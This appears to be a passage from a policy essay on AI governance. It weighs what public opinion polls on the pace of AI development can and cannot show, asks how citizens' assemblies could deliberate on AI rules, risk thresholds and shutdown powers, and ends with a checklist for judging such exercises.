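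Mentioning the race with China doesn't seem to change many minds. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China", 8 in 10 chose careful development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

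Believing that advanced AI is coming doesn't make people want to leave developers alone either. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, the Future of Life Institute found strong support for regulation, even though most respondents expected somebody to build superhuman AI. The institute takes a side in this debate, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but independent polls also show support for regulation.

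These polls are good evidence that the public is worried about the pace, but they are much less useful for deciding what to do about it, because the answers depend so much on the question. Quinnipiac and CBS polled adults about a week apart, and their results differed by 22 points. Most of the gap came from people who wanted companies to stop altogether, who made up 30% of respondents in one poll and 12% in the other. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to stop and a point at which work could resume, and CBS's did not. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, though the pollsters also use different methods.

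The answer options in a poll also affect its results. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 16% weren't sure, against 1% in the Fox News poll a month earlier. Some people who seem to have a view may have formed it while answering. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found 82% to 86% support for three controls on AI, but it asked likely voters whether they agreed or disagreed with each one, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured a pause in both AI development and data centre construction. Someone who objects only to a nearby data centre might well have said yes.

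No respondent in these polls had to say how many months of delay they would accept, or what they would give up if China kept going. The results also don't settle who should write the rules. Gallup found that 97% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety, but 54% thought the government should create them and 53% thought companies should do so together. Only 16% would let each company make its own. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. A deliberative poll could start with the same questions and measure which opinions people still hold after debating them.

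### One assembly, two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 about five months later, in November. An assembly can easily take that long. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes a jury of 24 people who met from September to December 2024 and whose recommendations appeared the following February. Organisers of the Swiss assembly spent several weeks recruiting members, and the assembly published its report three months after its first session.

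Suppose a government had convened an assembly in the month when Fable 5 came out.

| Date | Hypothetical assembly | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | The government sets the question, and organisers send invitations | Releases Fable 5 |
| July–August | Organisers draw the members and prepare a briefing | Sells Fable 5 |
| September–October | The members meet over four weekends | Calls for the industry to slow down |
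| November | The members publish their recommendations | Releases Fable 5.2 and postpones a training run |
| February 2027 | The government's reply is due | May already be training a successor |

If the assembly had been asked whether Anthropic should release Fable 5, it would have answered when customers were already moving to Fable 5.2. To report before June, it would have had to start in January, when outsiders could not yet have tested the model. Collingridge was writing about technologies that took decades to spread, but here the same dilemma arises within half a year.

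The assembly would do better to work on a rule. A two-year rule would cover four or five models from a developer that releases one every five months, as well as every other developer's models. Members can also consider a rule before they know whose product it will stop. Once a company has a finished model and a launch date, it has a strong reason to lobby for an exception.

Risk thresholds are especially suitable for public deliberation. Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could make the other three worse. Specialists can test for each risk, while an assembly considers how much risk people should accept. Austin quotes Altman's view that everyone should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. He may be right, but running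 OpenAI doesn't give him the authority to decide how much harm other people should accept.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly held before an emergency could set limits on what officials may do when there is no time to consult anybody, and that an assembly could later review whether they stayed within them. California could use an assembly this way for the shutdown power in its November report. Members might decide what evidence would justify an order, how long it could last without a judge's approval, and who could appeal. If they started in January, they could report by early summer, before the legislature passes many of its bills, usually in September.

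Standing rules go out of date, as Anthropic found with its own. A rule about what a model can do should last longer than one about how much computing went into it, because better methods keep reducing the computing a given ability requires. But every rule should still have a review date. The same members, who would already know the subject, could come back for a weekend whenever testers found an ability nobody had considered. That would keep mistakes easy to correct, as Collingridge recommended.

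Some individual decisions may still deserve their own public deliberation. For example, if a developer published the weights of a model far more capable than any other open model, nobody could reverse the release. Two weeks of online deliberation beforehand would be a small delay by comparison.

### A checklist for judging an exercise

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* shows organisers how to run an assembly, from choosing an issue to acting on the results. An outside observer can learn most of what they need to judge an exercise by asking four questions.

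1. **Was "whether" on the agenda, or only "how"?** Ask for the exact wording and who wrote it. Members should have been free to recommend that nobody go ahead, and whoever received the recommendation needed the power to follow it. An exercise limited to "how" can still be useful, as in Snohomish County, but a developer can't cite it as public consent to build something.
2. **Was the evidence balanced?** Find out who chose the experts, who paid them, and whether the developer's critics checked the briefing as well as its supporters. Members should have been able to call witnesses of their own. Where the question turned on a model's abilities, check whether they saw the developer's test results or only a summary that the developer wrote.
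3. **Did it come before the commitment?** Compare the date of the recommendations with the dates on which the developer started training, signed contracts or announced a launch. A company may formally be free to change its mind and still have spent too much to do so.
4. **Did anyone have to answer it?** There should be a named person or body, a deadline, and a duty to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes warnings that online platforms can attract plenty of participants without giving them real influence, unless an institution has committed itself. After the deadline, look for a decision that came out differently because of the exercise. If the developer accepted only what it had already planned to do, there won't be one.
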